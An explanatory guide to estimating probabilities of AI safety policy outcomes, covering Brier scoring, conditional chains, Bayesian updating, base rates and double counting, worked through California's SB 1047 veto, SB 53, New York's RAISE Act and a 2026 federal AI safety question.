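# Estimating the Probability of an AI Safety Policy Outcome from Conditional Claims and Analogues

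## Probabilities, analogues and chains of conditional claims

A policy forecast is a probability that a government, legislature or regulator will take a particular step by a particular date. In AI safety, the step may be a law that requires developers to test their models, an order that restricts the release of one model, or a treaty that limits the computing power used for training. Statistics alone are a poor guide to such outcomes because few have happened before and most need several people or bodies to agree in turn. Forecasters therefore split the outcome into smaller claims, give each a probability, look for similar past cases, and combine the parts using the rules of probability. Most mistakes come from applying these rules to claims that depend on one another.

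One example illustrates probabilities, analogues and chains of conditional claims. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require the developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety plan and submit to an outside audit. The bill must pass a committee, then both chambers, and then go to the governor. The question is whether it will become law by 31 December. The bill and all its numbers are invented.

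The question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it ends as yes or no, before anyone can forecast it. The criteria should cover whether the bill still counts if the senate strikes out the audit, and whether it counts if the governor signs in December but the duties begin two years later. Two forecasters who interpret these cases differently are forecasting different events, so their probabilities can't be meaningfully compared.

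### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is one person's probability for a claim, from 0 to 100%. A forecaster with a credence of 40% in the bill would think 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it becomes law. Stating credences as numbers reveals disagreements that words can hide. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a survey in which Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people what probabilities they attached to various phrases. Most answers for a "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%. Two advisers could therefore both call the law a real possibility but mean such different probabilities that one hires auditors and the other ignores it.

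Forecasters are calibrated if their claims come true about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred bills a 40% chance of becoming law, about forty of them will. Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated. The meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the paper that founded the modern way of scoring forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

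A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts. If the bill dies in committee, a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance of becoming law has not made an error, since that forecast also gave it a 60% chance of failing. A speaker on the podcast episode *How to Forecast the Future* points out that one result can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%. One result is still slight evidence for one forecast over another. If the bill becomes law, the result favors a forecaster who gave it 80% over one who gave it 40%, because the first considered the event twice as probable.

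The usual measure for a record is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f (from 0 to 1) and the result o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not):

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the bill becomes law and 0.16 if it fails, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of questions is the average of their individual scores. Brier originally added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

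The score has a property that makes it useful: forecasters do best, on their own expectations, by stating what they believe. If the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), and the term (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes 40% but announces 10% raises their expected score from 0.24 to 0.33.

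Calibration alone is a weak test of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far each stated probability lies from the frequency that followed it, and the refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases that received the same forecast. A forecaster who gives every bill in the legislature a 20% chance, because a fifth of bills pass, can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which bills are more likely to pass.

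Eight or ten policy forecasts are far too few for the score to separate skill from luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, calculates how many are needed when the questions are evenly balanced. A forecaster whose probabilities are all ten points off incurs an average penalty of only 0.01 per question, while chance moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. Over 100 questions, that forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true probabilities, and over 400 questions a 2% chance. MacKay won a football forecasting tournament in 2010 by a margin of 0.002 and, on this reasoning, attributes the win to luck.

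Comparing forecasters' average scores also fails when they answer different questions, because anyone can earn an excellent average by giving a 2% chance to bills that have no sponsor. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each score with the mean and spread of all scores on the same question. Forecasting tournaments allow this kind of comparison because many people answer the same questions. Generalists with a record of high accuracy in these tournaments are called superforecasters.

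### Chains, routes and scenarios

The bill has to clear several steps, and a forecaster can give each its own probability. Each such claim is a node. The probability of a node on the assumption that another claim is true is a conditional probability, written P(B|A) and read as "the probability of B given A". When the outcome needs every step, the chain rule applies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

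If a committee passes a bill with probability 80%, both chambers then pass it with probability 75%, and the governor signs it with probability 60% if it arrives, the probability that it becomes law is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.36. The 75% applies only if the committee has passed the bill. Before any vote, the probability that the bill clears both chambers is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. To estimate the conditional figure, the forecaster has to imagine that the committee has passed the bill and ask what else would probably be true. The sponsor might have allies, for example, or the industry might have decided to accept the bill. Forecasters who skip this step tend to set the later conditional probabilities too low. Critics call the general habit of lowering a probability by listing many stages the multiple-stage fallacy.

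In this state, the bill becomes law if the governor signs it, if the governor lets the deadline pass without acting, or if the legislature overrides a veto. These routes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add. In this imagined forecast, the bill has a 60% chance of reaching the governor's desk. Of the bills that get there, 60% are signed, 5% become law without a signature and 35% are vetoed, and the legislature overrides one veto in twenty. The routes contribute 36%, 3% and about 1%, so the probability of a law is 40%, four points higher than the estimate from the signature route alone.

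Adding probabilities works only for routes that cannot both happen. If the same text might also pass as part of the state budget, both events could occur in one year, and the forecaster has to subtract the overlap: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The law of total probability combines the two operations. The forecaster divides the future into scenarios that cover every possibility and do not overlap, estimates the outcome within each, and weights each estimate by the probability of its scenario:

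P(law) = P(law|S) × P(S) + P(law|not S) × P(not S)

Let S be open opposition from the largest AI developers, with a probability of 50%. If they oppose the bill, it has a 25% chance; if they stay quiet, 55%. The average is again 40%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) extends the method to conditional trees, in which every branch splits again on a further question. The forecaster adds up the outcome's probabilities at the ends of all the branches, weighting each by the probability of reaching that end. A split is useful only if the outcome's probability differs between branches. The paper's example of a useless first question in a tree about AI catastrophe is whether the Red Sox win the World Series.

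The sum will often differ from the forecaster's first guess. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who starts at 10%, then estimates the probability of a related event and the two conditional probabilities, which together imply 13%. Neither figure is automatically right, but the mismatch means that at least one of the four numbers needs another look. Molly also bans conditions that share criteria with the outcome. "The governor holds a signing ceremony" would be a worthless condition for the bill, since it assumes nearly everything the forecaster is trying to estimate.

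Open opposition from developers would make the committee, the chambers and the governor all less likely to approve. This makes it a common cause, which is a fact or event that raises or lowers the probability of several nodes together. Working out the chain separately for scenarios with and without the opposition accounts for its influence. This matters more when there are more decision-makers, such as when many governments must agree to the same pause.

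### Updating on news

If S is a piece of news that has not arrived yet, the two conditional probabilities are the forecasts that a consistent person will hold after learning whether S is true. By the law of total probability, today's forecast must equal the average of those two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Forecasters often overlook this constraint.

In the committee vote example, the bill has an 80% chance of passing the committee and a 40% chance of becoming law. If it passes the committee, its probability of becoming law rises to 50% (0.40 divided by 0.80). If it fails, the probability falls to zero. The forecast therefore has an 80% chance of rising by ten percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by forty, so its expected change is zero.

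*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) derives the requirement from the law of total probability and argues that it singles out Bayes' rule as the way to revise beliefs. In one example, an analyst has seen five successes in five trials and holds an 84% credence that the chance of success is an unknown number rather than exactly one half. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 80%, would raise that credence to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 60%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 84%, so anticipating the sixth trial gives the analyst no reason to change the credence.

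A forecaster who puts the bill at 40% but expects to put it at 60% by the summer should put it at 60% now. A list of future events that would all raise the forecast is incomplete, because the forecast has to fall if those events don't happen. This applies to update conditions, which are events named in advance that would change the forecast, ideally with the size of the change. Each condition also implies a change in the forecast if the deadline passes without the event.

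Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 40% forecast means odds of 2 to 3.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, the governor's chief adviser might speak in favour of the bill at a hearing. The forecaster thinks this would happen in 30% of the cases in which the bill becomes law and in 10% of the cases in which it does not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so a speech in favour raises the odds from 2:3 to 2:1, or from 40% to 67%. If the adviser does not speak in favour, the likelihood ratio is 70% divided by 90%, about 0.78, which lowers the forecast from 40% to 34%.

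| News | Probability of the news | Forecast afterwards | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee passes the bill | 80% | 50% | 40 points |
| Committee rejects the bill | 20% | 0% | 0 points |
| Adviser speaks in favour | 18% | 67% | 12 points |
| Adviser does not | 82% | 34% | 28 points |

For each of the two events, the contributions add up to the current 40%. A forecaster can run the same check on any set of update conditions. If the contributions don't add up to the current probability, some of the stated numbers are inconsistent with one another.

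Likelihood ratios for successive pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if each ratio is conditional on the earlier evidence. After the adviser's speech, a friendly remark from the governor is less surprising than it would have been before, whether or not the bill will pass, and its likelihood ratio will usually be closer to 1.

### Base rates and events without precedent

So far the probabilities for the bill have come from the inside view, which considers the bill itself, its committee, its governor and its opponents. The outside view starts from other cases. An analogue is a single past case used as a guide. A reference class is a set of analogues from which the forecaster takes a frequency or an average, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the contrast between the two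 views with two reports on when AI would match the full range of human abilities. Ajeya Cotra took an inside view and estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system. Tom Davidson assumed almost nothing about how AI works and relied on the record of other ambitious technologies.

The outside view is difficult to apply because the forecaster has to choose a reference class. Perhaps 25% of all bills in this legislature become law, but the figure might be 10% for bills that a major industry opposes and 45% for bills whose sponsor chairs the relevant committee. The safety bill could belong to all three classes, and no rule of probability determines which one to use. Bills in a narrower class resemble the safety bill more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the frequency with which they pass is less reliable.

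Bayes' rule can combine the two views. The forecaster starts from the base rate and treats the particulars as evidence. For example, if the base rate is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the fact that the sponsor chairs the committee has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 2 to 3, which is 40%. If the base rate came from chair-sponsored bills, it already reflects that fact, and the forecaster must not apply it again.

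Many AI policies have no precedent, and a plain frequency would then be zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial and that, before any evidence, all values of that chance are equally probable. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If a legislature has debated an AI safety bill in each of ten yearly sessions and passed none, the formula gives a probability of 1/12, about 8%, that it will pass one in the next session.

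The answer depends on what counts as a trial. If the ten sessions saw forty separate bills, the rule gives 1/42, or 2.4%, for the next bill. That is the relevant figure if the question concerns one named bill, whereas the 8% is the chance that the state passes any such bill in the coming session. With time the choice is harder to defend. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, consider a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial yields a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet too; treating it as ten yearly trials yields 11/21, about 52%. Nothing about the earthquakes has changed between the two calculations. For an event that has not occurred in a period T, they propose that the probability of its not occurring in a further period t is

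1 / (1 + t/T)

This does not depend on the unit of time. Ten years without a safety law would give a 1/11 chance, about 9%, of one passing in the eleventh year.

More seriously, both formulas usually overestimate the probability of unprecedented events. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that an observer using the rule in 1950, just after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, would have put the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 50%. The essay proposes enlarging the denominator, so that after N years without the event the probability for the next year is 1/(N + M + 2). M is chosen to give a reasonable first-year probability based on reference classes. If about one in twenty comparable regulations pass on the first attempt, M is 18, and after ten failed sessions the probability is 1/30 instead of the 1/12 that Laplace's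 rule gives.

How fast failures should lower the first estimate depends on how firmly the reference classes support it. Epoch AI explains the adjustment through the number of imaginary successes the forecaster starts with. If the initial chance is 1 in 100, a hundred failures halve the estimate to 1 in 200 with one imaginary success, but lower it only to 1 in 110 with ten. In policy work, the first estimate therefore largely determines later estimates for a long time, and it depends on the forecaster's choice of analogues.

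### Double counting

Double counting means letting one fact, cause or analogue move the final probability more than once, as if it were several independent ones. Karger and colleagues try to prevent this by asking experts for early indicators that correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with each other. Molly notes that two questions may be nearly the same to one forecaster and separate to another. In policy forecasts, double counting takes three main forms.

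- Multiplying unconditional probabilities of linked nodes. The forecaster multiplies P(A) by P(B) where the chain rule calls for P(B|A), although a common cause moves both. Industry opposition then drags the product down at the committee vote and again at the floor vote, even though a bill that has come through the committee has already overcome part of it.

- Applying two reports of the same fact as separate evidence. Two newspapers carry the same private remark by the governor, and the forecaster multiplies the odds by a full likelihood ratio for each. Once the first story is known, the second is about as probable whether or not the bill will become law, so its own ratio is close to 1.

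- Letting one analogue sit in several reference classes. A safety bill that a neighbouring governor vetoed may appear among technology bills, among bills that industry opposed and among bills from the same region, and a forecaster who averages the three base rates has used that veto three times. The classes may then agree because they contain the same case, which is much weaker support than agreement between classes with no members in common.

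## California's SB 1047: a bill, a base rate for vetoes and a result to score against

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good first case because its outcome is known. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the harms and notes that the bill would have made developers liable. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed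 by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have had to be able to switch off the models they directly controlled. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, describes its core as a requirement that anyone spending $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a safety plan.

### Two linked nodes

A forecaster in the summer of 2024 needed two probabilities:

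P(law) = P(legislature passes it) × P(governor signs it | legislature passes it)

This leaves out two minor ways a bill can become law, without the governor's signature or through a veto override, which needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom, reports that governors seldom leave bills unsigned and that the last override was in 1979.

The governor's attitude affected both nodes. In August 2024, thezvi pointed out in *AI #78* that the bill would probably never have reached Newsom's desk if he had let it be known that he would veto it. Newsom gave no sign either way. This matters for any forecast that starts from his veto rate, because legislators tend to drop or rewrite bills that a governor openly rejects, so the ones that reach his desk are mostly acceptable to him. If he is still silent when a bill arrives, legislators have not been able to screen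 it this way, and its passage is weaker evidence than usual of what he will do.

Late amendments affected both nodes too. Wiener dropped a planned state agency and most of the state's power to act against a developer before any harm occurred. thezvi thought this made the bill more likely to pass. The changes also won over Anthropic, an AI developer that had asked for many of them, which removed one reason for a veto. The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post told from the supporters' side. After those votes, the first node was at 100% and only the governor's decision was uncertain.

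### The forecasts and their dates

People forecast the bill's outcome on three public sites. On Polymarket they bet real money, on Manifold they bet mostly play money, and on Metaculus they enter probabilities without betting. In a betting market, the price of a share that pays out if the event happens is used as the crowd's probability.

According to thezvi, Polymarket's price for enactment fell from 46% to 20% on 17 September, when Newsom spoke publicly of the bill's possible "chilling effect" on the AI industry. The odds of enactment went from 46:54 to 20:80, which by Bayes' rule implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.29. Traders therefore treated the remark as about 3.4 times as likely from a governor who would veto the bill as from one who would let it become law.

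Manifold's main question, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, stood at 26% around 20 September. At about the same time, traders on *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put 77% on a veto, 17% on a signature and 6% on the deadline passing without a decision. Either of the last two outcomes would make the bill law, and together they add up to 23%. That is three points below the main question, a small gap for two separate markets.

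The last community forecast on Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) was 1%, from 118 forecasters. The question stayed open until 30 September, a day after the veto, so forecasters may simply have been responding to the news. Around 20 September, Manifold traders betting on how the Metaculus question would resolve priced it at 23%. Because the two numbers come from different platforms, they do not show that the Metaculus forecast fell from 23% to 1%.

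The three sites also asked slightly different questions. Metaculus required the governor's signature. Polymarket counted any route into law by 30 September, including an override, according to the rules reproduced on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. Manifold's main question also allowed amendments so long as the bill kept its substance. If traders had read the Metaculus rules literally, Manifold's copy of that question should have traded at 17%, the price of a signature, but it traded at 23%, the combined price of a signature and of the bill becoming law without one. In markets with a few hundred traders at most (Polymarket had 519), careless reading can easily move a price by six points.

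### Checking the 15% veto rate

While the bill was on Newsom's desk, a participant in an online forum asked why people put the chance of a veto at about 50% when Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. The participant acknowledged that the rate might be higher for controversial bills, but said state politicians did not seem to find this one very controversial.

One participant put the probability of a veto at 80%, arguing that Newsom had little to gain by signing and would not want to anger large technology companies or Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who represents San Francisco and had come out against the bill. This participant thought the base rate deserved little weight because Pelosi so rarely denounced state bills. Another guessed about 60%. Others pointed to Newsom's national ambitions, which gave him more reason than state legislators had to please party leaders.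 They also pointed to the seven Democratic votes against the bill, a number that one commenter suspected, without having checked, was among the highest for any bill to reach him.

The original participant asked for evidence that contested bills are vetoed more often and had found none apart from the Manifold price. That price was weak evidence. The person who guessed 60% was betting on a veto largely as an emotional hedge, so that they would at least win the bet if the bill failed. A forecaster who treats such a price as evidence, and then trades on the resulting estimate, also feeds the crowd's opinion back into the market.

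The 15% figure itself is about right. *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills he received from 2019 to 2025, or 14%. From 2019 to 2023, the only complete years when people were forecasting SB 1047, he vetoed 619 of 4,518, or 13.7%. The yearly rate ranged from 7.9% in 2021 to 16.5% in 2019.

The bill's timing suggests a slightly higher figure, because SB 1047 passed at the end of the session, and Newsom vetoes a larger share of the bills that reach him then. Two days before he decided on it, Jefferson Public Radio's *Gavin Newsom is vetoing 1 of every 5 bills. Here’s why* (2024) counted 102 vetoes among about 560 bills handled since the legislature adjourned, or 18%. The rate was still 18% when he finished. The reasons for vetoes suggest a lower figure. CalMatters found that Newsom cited the budget in about 40% of them,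 and SB 1047 was not mainly a spending bill. Without the budget vetoes, the late-session rate drops to about 11%. The two adjustments roughly cancel, so the starting point stays at 15%.

The dispute in the forum is then about a likelihood ratio. Starting from 15%, or odds of 3 to 17, a forecaster needs a ratio of 5.7 to reach 50%, 8.5 to reach 60% and 22.7 to reach 80%. The 80% forecast is right only if opposition like that facing SB 1047 is nearly 23 times as common among the bills Newsom vetoes as among those he signs. Nobody in the exchange put the disagreement in these terms, though doing so would have shown how strong the evidence from Pelosi's statement and the companies' lobbying had to be to support that forecast.

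Those objections also overlapped. Pelosi's statement relied on the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and mentioned a letter against the bill from other members of Congress. Astral Codex Ten quotes a report that the letter also prominently cited an article by Li. The three objections should therefore count as little more than one piece of evidence about the bill's merits. They are stronger evidence about what Newsom would do, because each revealed another ally he would disappoint by signing, but a forecaster who multiplied the odds by a full likelihood ratio for each would still be double counting.

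### Narrower reference classes

A forecaster can look at past bills that resemble SB 1047 more closely, starting with other AI bills, instead of adjusting the broad rate. Newsom said in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. CalMatters' survey of that season's vetoes includes one other AI bill, SB 1220, which would have stopped state agencies from replacing call-center workers with AI. That makes one veto in at least fourteen bills, or about 7%, though a full count of AI vetoes might raise it. Using this narrower class therefore lowers the estimated chance of a veto. But the class matches SB 1047 in subject and hardly in politics, since thezvi describes most of the signed bills as a grab bag of labeling duties and rules on deepfakes and digital replicas.

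"Contested technology bills" seems a closer reference class, but it requires a definition of "contested". Newsom vetoed SB 961, another of Wiener's bills, which would have required new cars to warn speeding drivers, after Republican legislators urged him to. He also vetoed SB 1220. He signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data and could expose them to copyright claims. Two of these three bills were vetoed, but 67% is not a usable base rate because both vetoed bills come from an article about vetoes. A fair class would start with a list of contested bills chosen without regard to their outcomes.

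Newsom's later decisions show how much such a list can vary. In September 2026 he signed limits on the use of AI to dismiss and monitor workers. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a substantial win for the unions. He also signed 13 bills on how children use social media and AI (CalMatters, *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law*, 2026). In the same season he vetoed a ban on selling sensitive personal data, calling it "a step too far" (Law360, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). A forecaster in 2024 could not have known about these decisions, but they make a 67% veto rate for contested technology bills look far too high.

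People in the forum cared most about the class of bills opposed by national figures in the governor's own party. One of them believed that Pelosi had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. If so, the class was empty, and Laplace's rule gives 50% for any empty class, so its match with the crowd's figure would be a coincidence.

| Reference class | Vetoes | Bills | Veto rate | Effect of one more veto among the same bills |
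|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bills, 2019–2023 | 619 | 4,518 | 13.7% | 0.02 points |
| Bills handled after adjournment, to 27 September 2024 | 102 | about 560 | 18% | 0.2 points |
| AI bills of 2024, without SB 1047 | 1 | at least 14 | about 7% | 7 points |
| Three technology bills picked by hand | 2 | 3 | 67% | 33 points |
| Bills that Pelosi opposed | 0 | 0 | none | no rate to change |

The smaller the reference class, the more the base rate depends on each case and on each decision about which cases to include. The same governor's record yields anything from 7% to 67%, so a forecaster who already expects a veto can choose a class that supports that view. It is safer to start from the 18% for late-session bills and state the adjustment openly. If the opposition of Pelosi and three of the largest developers (OpenAI, Google and Meta) is given a combined likelihood ratio between 5 and 10, the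 probability of a veto is between 52% and 69%. The likelihood ratio is a judgment, but other people can see it and dispute it. The result also suggests that the crowd's 50%, before Newsom had said anything in public, was a reasonable estimate given the base rate and the politics.

### Scoring the forecasts

The bill did not become law, so the Brier score of each forecast is the square of the probability it gave to enactment.

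| Forecast of enactment | Date | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall veto rate of 15%, unadjusted | from passage in August | 85% | 0.72 |
| Polymarket, before the governor's remark | 17 September | 46% | 0.21 |
| Polymarket, after the remark | 17 September | 20% | 0.04 |
| Manifold | about 20 September | 26% | 0.07 |
| Metaculus, final | by 30 September | 1% | 0.0001 |

Manifold's 26% scores three times better than Polymarket's 46%, but Manifold's traders had heard the governor's remark and Polymarket's had not. Once both groups knew about it, Polymarket was slightly ahead. Metaculus handles this problem by also scoring everyone's forecast at one fixed time, which for this question was 9 August, three days after it opened. The legislature was still considering the bill then, so a forecast had to cover both passage and signature. Someone who gave passage a 70% chance and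 then applied the 85% chance of signature would have forecast 60% and scored 0.35. Three weeks later, after the bill had passed, the same person with the same view of Newsom would have forecast 85% and scored 0.72. The earlier score is better only because the forecaster was unsure the bill would pass, which it did.

After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, said the outcome had been obvious to anyone paying attention once Newsom spoke of a chilling effect. thezvi replied that, if so, traders had passed up free money. Ball might well have been right, but the table can include only judgments that gave a probability and were dated before the veto.

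The veto is evidence against using 85% for SB 1047, because the Manifold crowd had given a veto a 74% chance and the base rate had given it 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 5. It is not evidence against the base rate itself. Micheli, in *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions*, counts 189 vetoes among the 1,206 bills of 2024, or 15.7%. A forecaster who gave every one of those bills an 85% chance of avoiding a veto would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.13. That forecaster would have scored 0.72 on each vetoed bill, including SB 1047, and 0.02 on each of the other 1,017. The forecaster's weakness would have been poor refinement, because every bill got the same forecast.

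### SB 53 and the limits of the analogue

Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the next year. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (the date given in Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*), exactly a year after the veto. Anyone who had treated SB 1047 as a close analogue and given SB 53 a 10% chance of becoming law would have received a Brier score of 0.81.

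The bill itself had changed most. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose their safety protocols, whereas SB 1047 had combined such protocols with liability and a shutdown requirement. After the veto, Ball had proposed that supporters break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, including one on transparency. Chris Micheli, the lobbyist who compiles the veto counts, told CalMatters that legislators mostly come back with bills that try to meet the objections in the veto message.

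The opposition had changed less. In late August 2025 Wiener was still negotiating with technology companies that opposed SB 53. The bill also still had to pass an Assembly committee and both chambers.

Newsom's stated position had shifted. In the 2024 veto message he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and promised to work with the legislature on a replacement. The same day, he named Li and two other academics to help design it. A second veto, of a bill mainly about publishing safety protocols, would have been awkward to explain. His stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Astral Codex Ten and thezvi both disbelieved this and attributed the veto to lobbying by donors and industry or to his presidential ambitions. He later signed SB 53, which is also a law about frontier models, and this supports their doubts. The reason for the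 first veto is the most useful part of the comparison for a forecaster, because the analogue's value depended on it. If model size had been the real obstacle, SB 53 should have failed too, but if the obstacle was the cost to industry, a lighter bill had a good chance.

In his post on the veto, thezvi listed developments that might persuade Newsom: a change in his political incentives, an AI incident, a much stronger generation of models, or a change of mind among his advisers. These were roughly update conditions, but he didn't estimate how much each would change the probability, so nobody could have used the list to calculate a new one as events happened.

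A reference class of bills that returned after a veto would have helped little. CalMatters reported that in 2025 Newsom vetoed six bills he had already vetoed once, but a forecaster cannot calculate a veto rate without knowing how many vetoed bills came back in total. A bill that returns unchanged is also a poor guide to one that its author has substantially rewritten.

Traders were no better informed. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* would have counted any new state law mainly about AI safety, not just SB 53. Its price was 51% in January 2025, 47% in June and 52% around September, before the market resolved yes on 4 October. Those prices have Brier scores of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.23, about the same as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Only about a dozen people had traded, and the price barely moved while the legislature considered SB 53.

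Once SB 53 had passed, a forecast of 85% from the base rate alone would have scored very well, at 0.02. Across the two bills, however, forecasting 85% each time averages 0.37, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Someone who gave 26% to SB 1047 because of the governor's remark, and 85% to SB 53 because nothing comparable had happened, averages 0.05.

The third case is New York's RAISE Act, which also requires AI developers to write and follow safety protocols. In December 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill, traders on Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* gave it a 43% chance of becoming law by the new year. It did, so the forecast scores 0.32. Of the three frontier safety bills that have reached a governor's desk, one was vetoed and two became law, so Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of a veto next time. With only three cases from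 two governors, the long record of ordinary bills is still the better place to start.

Newsom is in his last months as governor of California, and in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop their own AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. What forecasters learned about his allies, donors and ambitions will not carry over to a successor, but the broad veto rate probably will. Micheli puts the average over the past decade, which includes years before Newsom took office, at 15%.

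## A federal AI safety requirement in 2026: updating on stated conditions

A federal AI safety requirement could come from any of several bills or from an executive order, whereas SB 1047 was one bill awaiting one governor's decision. On 26 July 2026, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance that a statute or order would be enacted during the year.

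Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* resolves the same way as the Metaculus question and reproduces its criteria. Between 1 January and 31 December 2026, a law or executive order must place at least one new AI safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI models. Mandated risk assessments, safety evaluations, incident reports and limits on deployment all qualify. The requirement must apply because of how capable or general a model is. Rules for one application, audience or type of content don't count, nor do rules on privacy, copyright or federal procurement.

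### Similar questions about different events

Other platforms asked similar questions, and their numbers for 2026 ranged from 9% to 37%.

| Question | Date | Probability | Executive order counts? | Law on one use of AI counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, first copy of Metaculus | 8 January | 37% | yes | no |
| Kalshi | 15 March | 32% | no | yes |
| Manifold, second copy of Metaculus | 9 May | 26% | yes | no |
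| Polymarket | mid-May | 30% | no | yes |
| Polymarket | 3 June | 9% | no | yes |
| Metaculus | 26 July | 21% | yes | no |

Manifold's 37% and 26% come from two separate markets, so the fall is not necessarily a trend. The January market had about three traders and the May market had 34. Both copy a Metaculus question and resolve the same way it does, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

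The wording of Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* should affect its price. It requires a signed bill that bans the creation or release of particular AI systems, limits how developers train them, limits how people use them, or requires human oversight. It excludes executive orders, which should push the price below Metaculus' number. A law that only barred chatbots from certain uses would count, which should raise the price. Duties to report incidents or submit to audits count on Metaculus but are not on Polymarket's list. Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, has a similar list but applies it to products built on language models. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, Kalshi also counts limits on Americans' use of foreign models, so its price should be a little higher than Polymarket's.

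In May the White House was openly studying an executive order, so the question that counted orders should have had the higher probability. Polymarket's question, which didn't count them, was four points higher instead. Traders may have expected a law on particular uses of AI, but the market was also very thin. Orrery's *The market moved* records a seven-point fall to 23% in one day, around 18 May, on about $151 of trading. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* shows that the price was 9% by 3 June, 12 points below Metaculus' July forecast. If the two crowds agreed about Congress and ignored the other differences in wording, the 12-point gap was the probability of a qualifying order without a law.

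### The order that forecasters called watered down

On 6 May, Bloomberg Law reported that the White House was considering an order requiring developers to prove new models safe before release. The price on Manifold's second copy rose about 12 points, to 31%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. An automated trading account on the same market raised its estimate from 12% to 45%, a ratio of 6. It based the increase partly on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks that had just cleared a committee. That bill concerns one application and one audience, so it could not have resolved the question as yes.

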